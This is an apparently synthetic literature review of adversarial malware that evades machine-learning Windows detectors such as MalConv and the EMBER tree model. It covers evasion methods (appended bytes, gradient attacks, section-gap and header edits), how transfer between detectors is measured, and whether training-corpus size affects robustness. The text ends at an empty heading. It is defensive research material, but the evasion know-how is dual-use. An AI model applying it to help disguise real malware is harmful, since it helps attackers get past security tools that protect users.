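# Transfer of adversarial malware between Windows malware detectors, and the effect of training-corpus size

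## How machine-learning detectors read Windows programs, and how transfer is measured

Adversarial malware is malicious software altered so that a machine-learning detector classes it as harmless, while it still does what it did before. The subject grew out of work on image classifiers, where small changes to a photograph's pixels can change the label a neural network gives it. Transfer occurs when a file altered to fool one detector also fools another. It matters because an attacker seldom has a copy of the detector that protects a victim's machine, but can train or download a different one and alter files to fool that. The better altered files transfer, the less a vendor gains by keeping its model secret, and the more a researcher can learn about commercial products by breaking a public model.

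EMBER, the first standard public dataset for malware detection, has 900,000 training files, whereas commercial models train on tens to hundreds of millions, according to *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020). A weakness in a model trained on a small corpus may come from having too little data, or it may come from the model's design and persist however much data is added.

A static detector classifies a file from its contents without running it. Dynamic analysis instead runs the program in an instrumented virtual machine and records what it does. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual reasons for avoiding dynamic analysis: it takes a lot of computing power, some malware can detect an analysis environment and behave differently inside it, and the environment may not resemble the machines that the malware targets. Static detection cannot be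 right about every possible program, even in theory, but *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) points out that it can stop a malicious file before it executes. Older antivirus software does this with signatures, which are hand-written rules that each match a small family of malware. A machine-learning detector instead gives each file a score, and its operator picks a threshold above which a file counts as malicious. With Anderson and Roth's model, a threshold that flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless files catches about 93% of malware, and one that flags just under 1% catches more than 98%. Evading a detector means bringing a malicious file's score below the threshold, so every evasion figure depends on the threshold chosen.

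### The PE file, and why it must still run

Windows programs come in the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with a DOS header and a short stub, both kept for compatibility with older Microsoft systems. Current versions of Windows need only two values from the DOS header: a two-letter signature and a pointer to the PE header. The PE header and the "optional" header (which every program needs) hold the information the Windows loader uses to place the program in memory, such as the processor type and the alignment of the contents. A section table follows, and then the sections themselves, which contain the compiled code, data, constants, icons and so on. Each section must start at a multiple of a fixed alignment value, so there are often small gaps of unused bytes between sections. Any bytes after the last section form the overlay, which the loader ignores.

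Careless changes to most of these parts can break the program. An image can remain recognisable after every pixel is changed slightly, but one wrong byte in a program's instructions or addresses can prevent it from loading or destroy its malicious behaviour. The altered file is then no longer malware, whatever verdict it gets. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways of handling this problem. Some researchers change the program quite freely and then run every version in an isolated environment to check that it still works, which is slow. Others use only content injection, which adds bytes, often from harmless programs, to parts of the file that do not affect how it runs.

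The literature describes the same difficulty in terms of two spaces. The problem space contains real files, and the feature space contains the lists of numbers by which a detector describes them. A function φ turns each file into its numbers. With images, an attacker can work directly in feature space, using the gradient to decide which way to move each number. With programs, as *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) explains, φ usually has neither an inverse nor a derivative, so a list of numbers that would pass as harmless may not correspond to any working program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) stresses that a legitimate change to a program can also have side effects, because it can move several features at once. Extra bytes, for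 instance, alter both the file size and the byte counts. A success rate measured in feature space counts lists of numbers, so it is not directly comparable with a rate that counts real files.

### Three detectors

Three designs recur in research on transfer, and Demetrio and colleagues describe all of them side by side.

MalConv, the network that Raff and colleagues published in 2017, classifies a program from its raw bytes, up to about two million of them. Longer files lose their tail and shorter ones receive padding. The network first replaces each byte value with a learned list of eight numbers, called an embedding, because byte values have no natural order of meaning. The values 116 and 117 are neighbours as numbers, yet in a given file one may be a letter in a name and the other the start of a machine instruction. MalConv then divides the sequence into windows of 500 bytes that do not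 overlap, and applies 128 filters to every window. A filter gives a high response where the window resembles a pattern from training. For each filter *k* the network keeps one number,

$$h_k = \max_i f_k(w_i), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 128,$$

where $w_i$ is the *i*-th window and $f_k(w_i)$ is the response of filter *k* to it. This step is global max pooling. It discards every response except the strongest, and with them all record of where the strongest one occurred. The last layers compute the score from the 128 numbers that remain. A file of 2 MB has about 4,200 windows, so at most 128 of some 4,200 can influence the verdict.

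Raff and colleagues chose this design partly because the headers of a PE file point to everything else in it, so the contents can be in almost any order and an informative pattern may appear anywhere. The pattern may appear only once, in which case averaging over the whole file would obscure it. Deeper networks on two million bytes also needed more memory than the available hardware had. The design's drawback is that MalConv treats a pattern in the program's code and the same pattern in bytes added later as equivalent. Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) measured this weakness in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*.

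The Coull network comes from the security company FireEye, where Jeffrey Johns presented essentially the same architecture in 2017. It also reads raw bytes, but only about 100 KB of them, and it has more layers. Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, describe a ten-number embedding followed by five alternating layers of convolution and pooling. The first layer has 96 filters, each eleven bytes wide, which move along the file one byte at a time. Pooling between layers covers small neighbourhoods, so features stay roughly in order and later layers can respond to arrangements, such as one string shortly after another. The final pooling covers the whole sequence, so the network does not preserve the exact addresses of features, but it does preserve their local arrangement, which makes the location of added bytes matter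 as well as their content.

Coull and Gardner examined trained versions of the network and found that they responded to a checksum of zero, the absence of the directory that a signed program contains, and the names of imported functions. Human analysts use the same clues. Coull and Gardner contrast this finding with an earlier analysis of MalConv, which located nearly all of its influential bytes in the file headers. Raff and colleagues, using a different method, had put the headers' share at 58 to 61%, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks.

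Because the Coull network reads only the first 100 KB of a file, alterations beyond that point cannot change its output. If a file altered there evades MalConv but not the Coull network, the cut-off may be the reason, rather than a more robust design. Studies also use different names for the Coull network. Demetrio and colleagues call it DNN-Lin or DNN-ReLU, depending on the mathematical function its layers apply, while Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) call it BBDnn in *EXE-Bench*. MalConv itself varies between studies, and Demetrio and colleagues used a copy that reads 1 MB.

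The EMBER GBDT classifies a file using a fixed list of numerical features instead of the byte sequence. Experts designed the features, and software computes them after parsing the file. Anderson and Roth's list includes sizes and flags from the headers, the properties of each section, the imported and exported functions, the frequency of each byte value, and statistics on the readable strings. Lists of names can be any length, so a hashing step assigns each imported function to one of 1,024 bins, which keeps the number of features the same for every file. Version 1 had 2,351 features, and version 2 has 2,381. According to *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022), the main addition was a group of features on the data directories, which are the entries in the optional header that point to structures such as the import table.

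A set of gradient-boosted decision trees then classifies the list. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual features and outputs a number. Training adds the trees one at a time, each to correct the errors of the sum so far, and the final sum is the score. Anderson and Roth used 100 trees with at most 31 end points each, and also trained a MalConv on the same programs. At a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, the trees caught about 93% of the malware in the test set and MalConv caught 92.2%. Two detectors can thus have similar accuracy on ordinary files while using quite different evidence, so accuracy alone does not show whether one altered file will fool both.

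*Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes a later shift among byte-reading detectors from convolutional networks like MalConv to Transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Ponte and colleagues add a family of "certifiable" detectors, which classify many randomly altered copies of a file, or many separate chunks of it, and take a majority vote. The vote makes it possible to prove that a sufficiently small change to the file cannot reverse the verdict. Their 2026 comparison still includes all three older designs.

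### The training corpora

Researchers find it hard to share Windows programs. Copyright protects most of the harmless ones, live malware is risky to distribute, and VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products, restricts what its customers may pass on. To get around this, Anderson and Roth published features and file fingerprints instead of the files. Harang and Rudd followed with a far larger set from the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs, and *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) updated the EMBER series. FireEye's collection, which Suciu and colleagues used, remains private.

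| Corpus | Files | Dates | Labels | Public contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER 2017 | 900,000 training; 200,000 test | 2017 or earlier; test files from the last two months of 2017 | 400,000 malicious (more than 40 antivirus detections); 400,000 harmless (none); 300,000 unlabelled | Features, fingerprints, code and a trained model; no programs |
| EMBER 2018 | 800,000 training; 200,000 test | Scanned in or before 2018 | 400,000 malicious; 400,000 harmless; 200,000 unlabelled; malware families | Features and fingerprints; no programs |
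| SOREL-20M | 12.7 million training; 2.5 million validation; 4.2 million test | January 2017 to April 2019 | Malicious or harmless, from several sources; behaviour tags | Features, metadata, trained models and 9.9 million disabled malware files; no harmless programs |
| EMBER2024 | 3.2 million, of which about 2.9 million are Windows programs | September 2023 to December 2024 | Malicious (at least five unrelated detections) or harmless (none); families and behaviour tags | Features, metadata, trained models and code; no programs |
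| FireEye private set | 12.5 million training; 3.8 million test | No published dates; test files later than training files | Malicious (2.2 million of the training files) or harmless | Nothing |

In EMBER 2017, 300,000 of the 900,000 training files have no label. Anderson and Roth included them for research on methods that can learn from unlabelled data, and an ordinary detector trains only on the other 600,000. FireEye's training set is about 21 times as large as this labelled portion. Comparing it with all 900,000 files gives a misleading ratio of 14.

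"EMBER" can also refer to several releases. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) lists three: the 2017 files with version 1 features, the same files with version 2 features, and the 2018 files with version 2 features. *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (2021) gives a total of one million for the 2018 files, but the comparison table in Joyce and colleagues appears to swap the totals for the two years. Anderson and Roth called the 2017 set relatively "easy" because it contains only files on which the antivirus products overwhelmingly agreed, and *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) notes that the 2018 set was meant to be harder. EMBER2024 has looser labeling rules and includes a small "challenge" set of malware that every antivirus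 product at first missed.

The EMBER and FireEye training sets differ in more than size. Malware makes up half of EMBER's labelled training files and about 18% of FireEye's. FireEye's analysts also drew their set from a pool of more than 33 million files in a way that kept common malware families from dominating it. If a detector trained on the FireEye set is easier or harder to fool than one trained on EMBER, size is only one possible cause.

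Even on unaltered files, more training data has not always improved detection. Raff and colleagues enlarged MalConv's training set from 400,000 files to about two million, and its accuracy on an independently collected test set, with malicious and harmless files weighted equally, rose from 88.1% to 94.0%. Coull and Gardner, however, trained the Coull network separately on 7.27 million and 15.62 million files (both sets separate from the 12.5 million in the table) and got a higher F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, with the smaller set (0.943 against 0.919). But half of the smaller set was malware, compared with only a fifth of the larger one, and the files came from different periods, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of size either.

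Who can use a corpus also depends on what it makes public. The EMBER GBDT can be trained on features alone, but MalConv and the Coull network need the programs themselves, both malicious and harmless. SOREL-20M omits the harmless programs because of intellectual property concerns. Researchers with a VirusTotal subscription can rebuild the smaller sets, though not always completely. Ponte and colleagues recovered nearly all of the labelled malware in EMBER 2017 but only 87% of the harmless files. No public set supplies the programs needed to train a byte-reading detector at production scale, which here means on more than ten million files. Evidence about such detectors has come from private data that outsiders cannot check.

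### Levels of access

How an attacker makes an adversarial file depends on their access to the model. In the white-box setting, they have full access and can compute the model's gradient. A single-step attack uses the gradient once, while an iterative attack recomputes it many times as the file changes. These attacks apply to MalConv and the Coull network but not directly to the EMBER GBDT, because it is built from decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient.

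An attacker with query access (the black-box setting) cannot inspect the model but can submit files and see the results. The detector may return a score, which shows whether a change has helped a little, or only a verdict, which is much less informative. Query-based attacks work against decision trees as well as neural networks, but the detector's owner can limit or log the queries.

An attacker with no access to the target model must rely on transfer, which means creating a file to evade a source model and then sending it unchanged to the target. The source may be a public detector or a substitute model that the attacker has trained to imitate the target. The attacker often trains a substitute on the target's outputs, so this method can overlap with query access.

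A transfer test runs an adversarial file on a detector other than the one it was made to evade, and the file can be made by any method. Suciu and colleagues made files with single-step attacks on one MalConv model and tested them on another trained on different data. Demetrio and colleagues included the EMBER GBDT partly to see whether files made against byte-reading networks would fool a model with hand-designed features. Ponte and colleagues made files with query-based attacks and tested each one on all the other detectors in their benchmark. Two models of the same design are more likely to share weaknesses than a neural network and a set of decision trees, so a transfer result means little unless both models and their training data are named.

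### Success rate and transfer rate

Let *S* be a set of malicious files that the source model *A* detects. For each file *x* in *S*, let *x′* be its altered version. The success rate is the share of altered files that *A* misses:

$$\text{success rate}(A) = \frac{\#\{x \in S : A \text{ misses } x'\}}{\#S}$$

The choice of *S* affects the result. Suciu and colleagues picked 400 files at random from those under 990,000 bytes that the model detected. The size limit excludes files too large to attack by appending bytes. In a separate sample of 200 malware files, 13% exceeded the 2 MB that MalConv reads, so a success rate over files of every size would have counted them as failures.

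The transfer rate brings in the target model *B*:

$$\text{transfer rate}(A \to B) = \frac{\#\{x \in S : A \text{ misses } x',\ B \text{ detects } x,\ B \text{ misses } x'\}}{\#\{x \in S : A \text{ misses } x',\ B \text{ detects } x\}}$$

The denominator includes only altered files that fooled *A* and whose originals *B* detected. If a file did not fool *A*, there is no success to carry over, and if *B* also missed the original, the alteration did not cause the miss. Suciu and colleagues apply both conditions.

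An invented example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose model *A* detects 1,000 malicious files but misses 380 of them after they are altered, a success rate of 38% for the attack. Model *B* detected the originals of 350 of those 380 files, and it misses the altered versions of 35 of the 350. The transfer rate is 35/350, or 10%. Dividing the same 35 files by all 1,000 gives 3.5%. Counting all the altered files that *B* misses out of the 380 gives 65/380, or 17%, because this includes 30 files whose originals *B* also missed. The highest of these figures is nearly five times the lowest, although all three come from the same experiment.

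All three figures are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. The 10% measures how far the two models share a weakness. The 3.5% is closer to what an attacker would care about, because it combines the chance of fooling *A* with the chance that the result carries over to *B*. An attack that fooled *A* 900 times in 1,000 could have the same transfer rate and still get far more files past *B*. The 17% includes malware that *B* would have missed without the alteration, so it would be above zero even if the alteration had done nothing.

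Published studies differ in this way. Ponte and colleagues test every altered file on the other detectors, whether or not it fooled the model it was made against, and report the share that each detector still catches. This share is useful for ranking detectors by how well they resist altered files, but subtracting it from 100% does not give the transfer rate defined above. The resulting figure tends to be lowered by failed attempts, which are included in the test files, and may be raised by originals that the target never detected.

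The transfer rate doesn't show whether the attack's chosen bytes were what fooled *B*. Some of the 35 files may have scored just above *B*'s threshold, where almost any change would have pushed them below it. A control that uses random bytes instead can reveal this, and Suciu and colleagues ran one on their source models. The rate is also less precise when fewer files qualify. With 35 files out of 350, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 14%. If the attack on *A* had been so weak that only 20 files qualified, and 2 of them had fooled *B*, the rate would still be 10%, but the interval would run from about 3% to 30%.

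## Does a larger training corpus make a detector harder to evade?

Three studies published between 2018 and 2023 attacked detectors of the same design trained on corpora of very different sizes. The detector trained on the larger corpus was usually easier to evade when the attack used the detector's gradient, but usually harder to evade when the attack worked by trial and error or just added harmless content. No study varied corpus size alone, so this pattern may have other causes.

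### Three versions of MalConv

Suciu and colleagues compared three versions of MalConv. They trained the Full model on FireEye's 12.5 million training files and the Mini model on 8,598 files from the same collection (4,000 harmless and 4,598 malicious), a size chosen to match earlier academic work. The EMBER model was the MalConv that Anderson and Roth had trained and released with their dataset.

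Of FireEye's 3.8 million test files, the Full model classified 89% correctly and the Mini model 73%. About 1.2 million of the files are malicious, so a detector that labelled every file harmless would be right 68% of the time, only 5 percentage points below Mini. A better measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Full had an AUC of 0.97 and Mini 0.82, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Suciu and colleagues quote an AUC of 0.99 for the EMBER model, but that figure comes from EMBER's own test files.

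To attack a model, they picked 400 malicious test files that it detected and added up to 10,000 bytes to the end of each. Depending on the run, the added bytes were random, copied from the start of harmless programs, or chosen by a single-step gradient attack. A separate attack used the same gradient method to choose bytes for the unused gaps between a file's sections. The table gives the highest success rate for the gap attack and the success rates with the most bytes added for the others, with 95% confidence intervals for samples of 400 files.

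| Manipulation | Mini (8,598 files) | EMBER (600,000 labelled files) | Full (12.5 million files) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes at the end | 0% (0–1%) | 0% (0–1%) | 0% (0–1%) |
| Bytes from harmless programs at the end | 9% (7–12%) | 2% (1–4%) | 1% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Single-step gradient attack, bytes at the end | 1% (0.4–2.5%) | 33% (29–38%) | 71% (66–75%) |
| Single-step gradient attack, unused gaps | Not tested | 15% (12–19%) | 28% (24–33%) |

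The ranking of the models depends on the attack. Copying harmless content worked best against the model trained on the smallest corpus, and the gradient attack worked best against the one trained on the largest. Luck in the choice of files cannot explain the difference between 33% and 71%, which has a 95% interval of 32 to 44 percentage points. For the unused gaps, the interval is 7 to 19 points. The 2% and 1% for harmless content are too close to separate EMBER from Full, though the results for that attack do separate Mini from both.

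The difference between EMBER and Full also grew with the number of added bytes. With 500 bytes, the smallest budget, the gradient attack fooled each model 13% of the time, so a comparison at that budget alone would have shown no effect of corpus size between them. Each increase in the budget raised the success rate more against Full than against EMBER. Success against Mini never rose above 2%.

The results of the attack on unused gaps are harder to interpret because it changed many more bytes against Full (an average of 1,117 of the 1,930 available) than against EMBER (291 of 2,103). Suciu and colleagues found that the EMBER model's gradient was very small in these gaps, so the attack left most of the bytes unchanged. The difference between the 28% and 15% therefore reflects both how the models reacted and the nearly fourfold difference in how many bytes the attack changed.

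In their 2019 conference slides, Suciu and colleagues summarised the result as "Larger training set leads to more vulnerable model". The paper limits the claim to single-step gradient attacks. That narrower claim fits the table better because the Full model resisted added harmless content at least as well as the others. A success rate also sets only a lower limit on a model's weakness. The 1% for Mini shows that one attack almost always failed against it, but a different attack might have succeeded.

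### The failed reproduction

An earlier experiment suggests that an iterative attack can evade a detector trained on only a few thousand files. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) trained MalConv on half of a collection of 13,195 files and attacked it with an iterative method. With 10,000 bytes added to the end of each file, 60% of 200 malicious files evaded the network. This result is an average over three random splits of the collection, with the network retrained on each.

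Suciu and colleagues wrote their own version of this attack, and none of their 400 altered files evaded detection. Sampling error cannot explain the difference between the two results. At 95% confidence, a rate of 60% in 200 files has an interval of roughly 53% to 67%, and the rate in Suciu and colleagues' test is below about 1%.

They deliberately padded short files with a special symbol, as Raff and colleagues had, rather than with the ordinary byte value zero that Kolosnjaji and colleagues used. As the attack ran, they also saw some bytes cycle through the same series of values without settling. They did not test whether the padding or the cycling caused the failure.

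Kolosnjaji and colleagues warned that their small corpus and shorter input length might make evasion easier. The small corpus cannot be the whole explanation, because the Mini corpus was of similar size and the attack failed there too. A fault in the new implementation or an unlucky choice of settings seems more likely. The Full model missed 71% of the files altered with a single gradient calculation, so it could be evaded with the same number of bytes. An iterative attack uses more information, so if it achieves nothing against the same model, the problem probably lies in the attack.

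Later evidence supports this reading. Demetrio and colleagues ran the attack from the 2018 paper against the released EMBER model and found it quite effective. This shows that the attack can work on a MalConv trained with far more than a few thousand files, and the zero in the reproduction is not evidence that a large corpus gives protection. The test was not an independent replication, because Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli worked on both papers.

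The two papers' results also differ for random bytes. Suciu and colleagues recorded no successes and contrasted this with the earlier paper's rate of up to 15%. File selection may explain the difference. Kolosnjaji and colleagues say they chose their 200 malicious test files at random, and do not mention removing those that the network already missed. Their network detected 84.7% of unaltered malware on average, so about 15% would have counted as evasive without any added bytes. If they kept those files, the 60% also includes some of them, though a corrected figure would still be far above zero.

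### Overfitting, gradients and position

Suciu and colleagues attribute the Mini model's behaviour to overfitting, meaning that the model learned peculiarities of its training files that do not hold for other files. A network whose training set has only 4,000 harmless programs may treat some of their byte sequences as signs of safety, and copying those sequences into malware will then sometimes change the verdict. A network trained on millions of programs gives the same sequences less weight.

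For the gradient attack, Suciu and colleagues propose that a model trained on more data encodes more about sequences of bytes, and that one gradient calculation therefore gives better guidance for the whole added block. A gradient gives the effect of changing each byte slightly while all the others stay the same. A single-step attack uses one gradient to change all the added bytes at once, so it works only if the separate effects still hold when the changes occur together. In the Mini model, bytes that each seem to help the attack alone may do nothing in combination.

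Coull and Gardner's study of the Coull network offers some indirect evidence that a larger corpus makes a detector harder to evade. They compared networks trained on 7.27 million and 15.62 million files and found that the filters in the first layer responded to narrower patterns with the larger corpus. They also traced the score of the WannaCry worm back to individual bytes. In the network trained on the smaller corpus, many stretches of the file lowered the score for no evident reason, and an attacker could exploit that kind of flaw by adding content copied from harmless files. The evidence is indirect because they did not attack either network. Their two corpora also differed in class balance, and even the smaller one was about twelve times the size of EMBER's labelled training set.

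No one has tested the explanation directly on the Mini, EMBER and Full models. If Mini resisted only because a single gradient calculation is a poor guide to it, an iterative attack should evade it much more often. The only iterative attack that Suciu and colleagues tried failed on every model, so it doesn't show whether the explanation is right. Kolosnjaji and colleagues reported a 60% evasion rate for a similarly small corpus, which suggests that Mini would not have resisted a more effective attack.

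It is also unclear whether the Mini model was overfitted. Overfitting usually shows up as high accuracy on training files and low accuracy on new ones, but Suciu and colleagues report only the accuracy on new files. They trained in batches of 80 files and went through the Mini corpus ten times, which updated the network's weights about 1,080 times. A single pass through the Full corpus updates them about 156,000 times. The Mini model may therefore have been undertrained. If so, training it longer on the same 8,598 files could have changed both its accuracy and its response to the attacks.

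The last part of their account concerns MalConv's disregard for position. Since the network keeps only the strongest response $h_k$ of each filter, added bytes that form new windows $a_1, \dots, a_m$ change that value to

$$h'_k = \max\left(h_k,\ \max_{j} f_k(a_j)\right) \ge h_k,$$

ignoring the padding that the new bytes replace. Added content can therefore raise a filter's value but cannot lower it. The verdict changes when the later layers treat some of the raised values as signs of a harmless program. Ten thousand bytes fill only 20 windows, compared with as many as 1,980 in the largest files that Suciu and colleagues attacked. If MalConv averaged the responses, those 20 windows would have about 1% of the influence. Because it takes the maximum, any of the 128 filters can draw its value from them, and it makes no difference that they come after the end of the program proper.

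In ordinary files, most of the windows that supply these values are near the beginning. Among 200 malware files, 79% of these windows were in the first half-megabyte. But 55% of the files were shorter than that, so the figure overstates any preference for early content.

An attack at the end of a file can succeed because MalConv does not take position into account. All three models share this design, so it does not explain why the success rate ranged from 1% to 71%.

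### What else differed between the models

The comparison between EMBER and Full is more relevant to modern detectors than the one between Mini and Full, since nobody would deploy a detector trained on 8,598 files, but it is less controlled. Mini and Full came from the same collection and the same code, whereas Anderson and Roth trained the EMBER model and Suciu and colleagues trained the Full model, on files from different sources. According to Demetrio and colleagues, the released EMBER model also reads only the first megabyte of a file, while the 2018 study describes MalConv as reading two megabytes.

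Class balance differs in both comparisons. Malware made up 53% of the Mini corpus and half of EMBER's labelled files, but only about 18% of Full. A detector that has seen mostly harmless files needs stronger evidence before it calls a file malicious. Suppose that a file's contents would justify a score of 80% if half of all files were malicious, which is odds of 4 to 1. With Full's mix of 2.2 million malicious and 10.3 million harmless files, the same evidence gives odds of

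$$4 \times \frac{2.2}{10.3} \approx 0.85,$$

or a score of about 46%. At a threshold of 50%, the file would count as malware in the first case and as harmless in the second. If Suciu and colleagues used one fixed threshold for all their models (they do not give a value), malware that the Full model detected may have had less far to fall.

The results for the other attacks limit how much class balance can explain. If a large share of the Full model's detections had been only just above the threshold, adding content of any kind should have pushed some of them below it. Random bytes pushed none of the 400 below, though this is a weak check because random bytes seldom resemble anything the filters respond to. Content from harmless programs, a better check, succeeded only 1% of the time. Class balance could still have made the gradient attack easier without leaving many files just above the threshold.

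The models were probably tested on different files, too. Suciu and colleagues required that the model under attack detect each original file, and the three models would not have detected exactly the same malware. The unused gaps averaged 2,103 bytes for EMBER and 1,930 for Full, which also suggests different samples. The Mini model was a poor detector, so the 400 files used against it may have been unusually blatant malware.

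Another source of uncertainty is that only one model was trained on each corpus. Training starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same files can differ in how easily they are fooled. The confidence intervals do not include this variation, because they describe only what might happen with another 400 files. To isolate corpus size, an experimenter would draw nested samples of, say, one hundred thousand, one million and ten million files from a single collection, keep the share of malware constant, train several networks on each sample, and attack them all with the same files at the same false-alarm rate.

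### The Coull network on two corpora

Demetrio and colleagues came closer to this design in some respects. They trained both versions of the Coull network, DNN-Lin and DNN-ReLU, on EMBER and again on a private collection of 16.3 million files. This is probably the FireEye collection from the earlier study, because that study's training and test files also total 16.3 million and Scott Coull worked on both papers. They set every threshold at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on EMBER's test files.

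They write in their introduction that corpus size did not seem to play a significant role in improving robustness, while the design of the network did to some extent. In their detailed results, however, the networks trained on the private corpus were less robust than those trained on EMBER in almost every white-box attack. Files made to evade other detectors also evaded the private-corpus networks more often. In the attacks that relied on queries alone, the private-corpus networks were more robust. The statement in the introduction is literally compatible with these results, since a larger corpus did not reliably improve robustness, but readers could easily take it to mean that the choice of corpus made no difference.

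Demetrio and colleagues suggest a reason for each half of the result. A network trained on more files may draw a more irregular boundary between malicious and harmless programs, which a small, well-chosen change can cross in more places. Query-based attacks start from random changes, and training on more files may make a network more tolerant of those. They did not test either idea separately.

Before any attack, at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, DNN-Lin detected 93% of the malware in EMBER's test files when trained on EMBER and 49% when trained on the private corpus. For DNN-ReLU, the figures were 95% and 50%. Demetrio and colleagues conclude that a larger and more diverse corpus does not necessarily help a network generalise. The private-corpus networks may have done worse partly because Anderson and Roth collected and labelled EMBER's test files in a similar way to its training files. There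 is no corresponding test of the EMBER-trained networks on the private collection.

This initial difference affects the robustness results because Demetrio and colleagues measure the share of altered files that a network still detects. Suppose one network detects 94 of 100 malicious files before an attack and 47 after it, and another detects 50 before and 25 after. The second ends with a much lower detection rate, but each has lost half of its detections. They would be equally robust if the attack's success rate counted only files detected at first. The private-corpus networks' lower initial detection rates may account for part of their weakness in the white-box attacks, but cannot explain the query-based results, where those networks did better despite them.

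The set of attacked files was also small, with 104 malicious programs from a public malware collection. Of these, 46% were grayware (unwanted software that is not plainly destructive) and 33% were backdoors. With 104 files, a detection rate of 50% has a 95% interval of about 41% to 59%. If two networks had been tested on separate samples of this size, a difference of less than about 14 points could easily have been chance. The comparison is more sensitive than that because all the networks were tested on the same files, and the pattern appeared in both versions of the network. But 37 of the 104 files are also in EMBER, so the networks trained on EMBER may have learned from some of them directly, possibly giving these networks an advantage.

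The Coull network's 100 KB input limit complicates the evidence that design matters. Demetrio and colleagues found that adding bytes to the end of a file did little against this network, because the limit cut off most of the added content. Changes near the start of a file are a better test, since both networks read that part. Partial DOS, an attack that edits a few dozen bytes of the obsolete DOS header, worked against MalConv but had little effect on the Coull network. By contrast, the white-box version of Shift, an attack that moves a program's first section to make room for new bytes, was effective against the Coull network but weak against MalConv, whose gradient was mostly zero in the altered region. These results show that a network's design affects which attacks succeed, but not that either design is harder to evade in general.

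### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies mostly agree in their detailed results but differ in their summaries. Suciu and colleagues report that more training data made MalConv more vulnerable, while Demetrio and colleagues report that it made little difference. In both studies, white-box gradient attacks worked better against the detector trained on the larger corpus, although one study used MalConv with a single-step attack and the other used the Coull network, mostly with iterative attacks. Attacks without gradients worked better against the detector trained on the smaller corpus in both studies, if copying harmless content and query-based attacks count as the same kind of attack.

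The second study also weakens one alternative explanation for the first study's result. Demetrio and colleagues set each threshold to a fixed false-alarm rate, which removed most of the effect that a different share of malware would have on a fixed threshold. Their private-corpus networks were still less robust to gradient attacks. However, those networks detected only half of the malware at the chosen thresholds, which is a new problem for the comparison.

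Agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups, because both compare EMBER with what is probably the same FireEye collection. If that collection makes networks easier to attack because of how FireEye sampled its malware families, or because so few of its files are malicious, the same effect would appear in both papers and look like an effect of size. The results are still evidence against the idea that production-scale training alone makes byte-reading networks resistant. The Full model had more training data than any academic group could assemble, and it still missed 71% of the files in one of the simplest gradient attacks.

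### Decision trees and later work

Results for decision trees come from a different research group and large corpus. In *The Power of MEME*, Rigaki and Garcia (2023) attacked two boosted-tree detectors that used the same 2,381 features. One was trained on EMBER's 2018 files and the other on SOREL-20M, whose training set is about 21 times as large as EMBER's labelled one. The study also attacked the antivirus program Microsoft Defender and a neural network trained on SOREL-20M. The attacks used only each detector's verdict. Of the four targets, the EMBER trees were the easiest to evade.

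Each attack also made more changes per file, on average, against the SOREL trees than against the EMBER trees. Rigaki and Garcia's own method, MEME, averaged 10.4 changes against the SOREL trees and 7.5 against the EMBER trees. When they chose the changes at random, the averages were 13.1 and 11.5. Files that never evaded the detector count at the maximum number of changes, so these averages reflect both how often an attack worked and how quickly.

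As in the other studies, the detectors differed in more than corpus size. The threshold for the EMBER trees allowed a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the threshold for the SOREL trees 0.2%. With a stricter limit on false alarms, a file needs a higher score to be labeled malicious, which normally makes evasion easier. The SOREL trees were still harder to evade, so the difference would probably have been larger at equal false-alarm rates. However, all the attacked files came from EMBER, and the two corpora differ in their dates and labels.

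The SOREL trees and the SOREL neural network share a training corpus, so comparing them gives a sense of how much the type of model matters. With MEME, the average number of changes rose from 10.4 for the SOREL trees to 11.9 for the network, a smaller difference than between the two sets of trees. With MAB, an older method, the average rose from 6.6 to 13.0 between the SOREL models, but only from 5.0 to 6.6 between the EMBER and SOREL trees. Whether the corpus or the type of model appears more important therefore depends on the attack.

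A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trained one detector on Windows corpora of different sizes and then tried to evade it. Several recent papers report related experiments. *Enhanced Consistency Bi-directional GAN (CBiGAN) for Malware Anomaly Detection* (2025) tests whether a larger set of harmless training files improves a detector, but it measures improvement by detection scores rather than resistance to evasion. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) added about 107,000 files, many of them obfuscated to hide their contents, to a training set built from EMBER and a smaller corpus. They then tested the detectors on other collections. Their experiment changes the kind of training file as well as the number, and it includes no attack designed to evade a particular model.

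*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) measures resistance to adversarial malware and compares features and protection methods, but all its detectors were trained on the same 24,000 files.

Only organisations with large private collections can easily run the missing experiment on byte-reading networks. The experiment is easier with decision trees. SOREL-20M's features are public, so anyone could train the same trees on samples of increasing size, and Rigaki and Garcia needed only 1,000 malicious programs to attack the trained models.

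## Testing evasive files on detectors they were not made for

Published tests of transfer between Windows malware detectors have given very different results. In one, almost none of the files that evaded one version of the MalConv network evaded another version. In another, more than 80% of evasive files transferred between MalConv and the EMBER GBDT, which differ in both design and features. If similarity between detectors mattered most, transfer should have been higher between the two versions of MalConv. The tests also used different attacks, which probably explains more of the disagreement than the choice of detectors does.

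### Detectors of the same design

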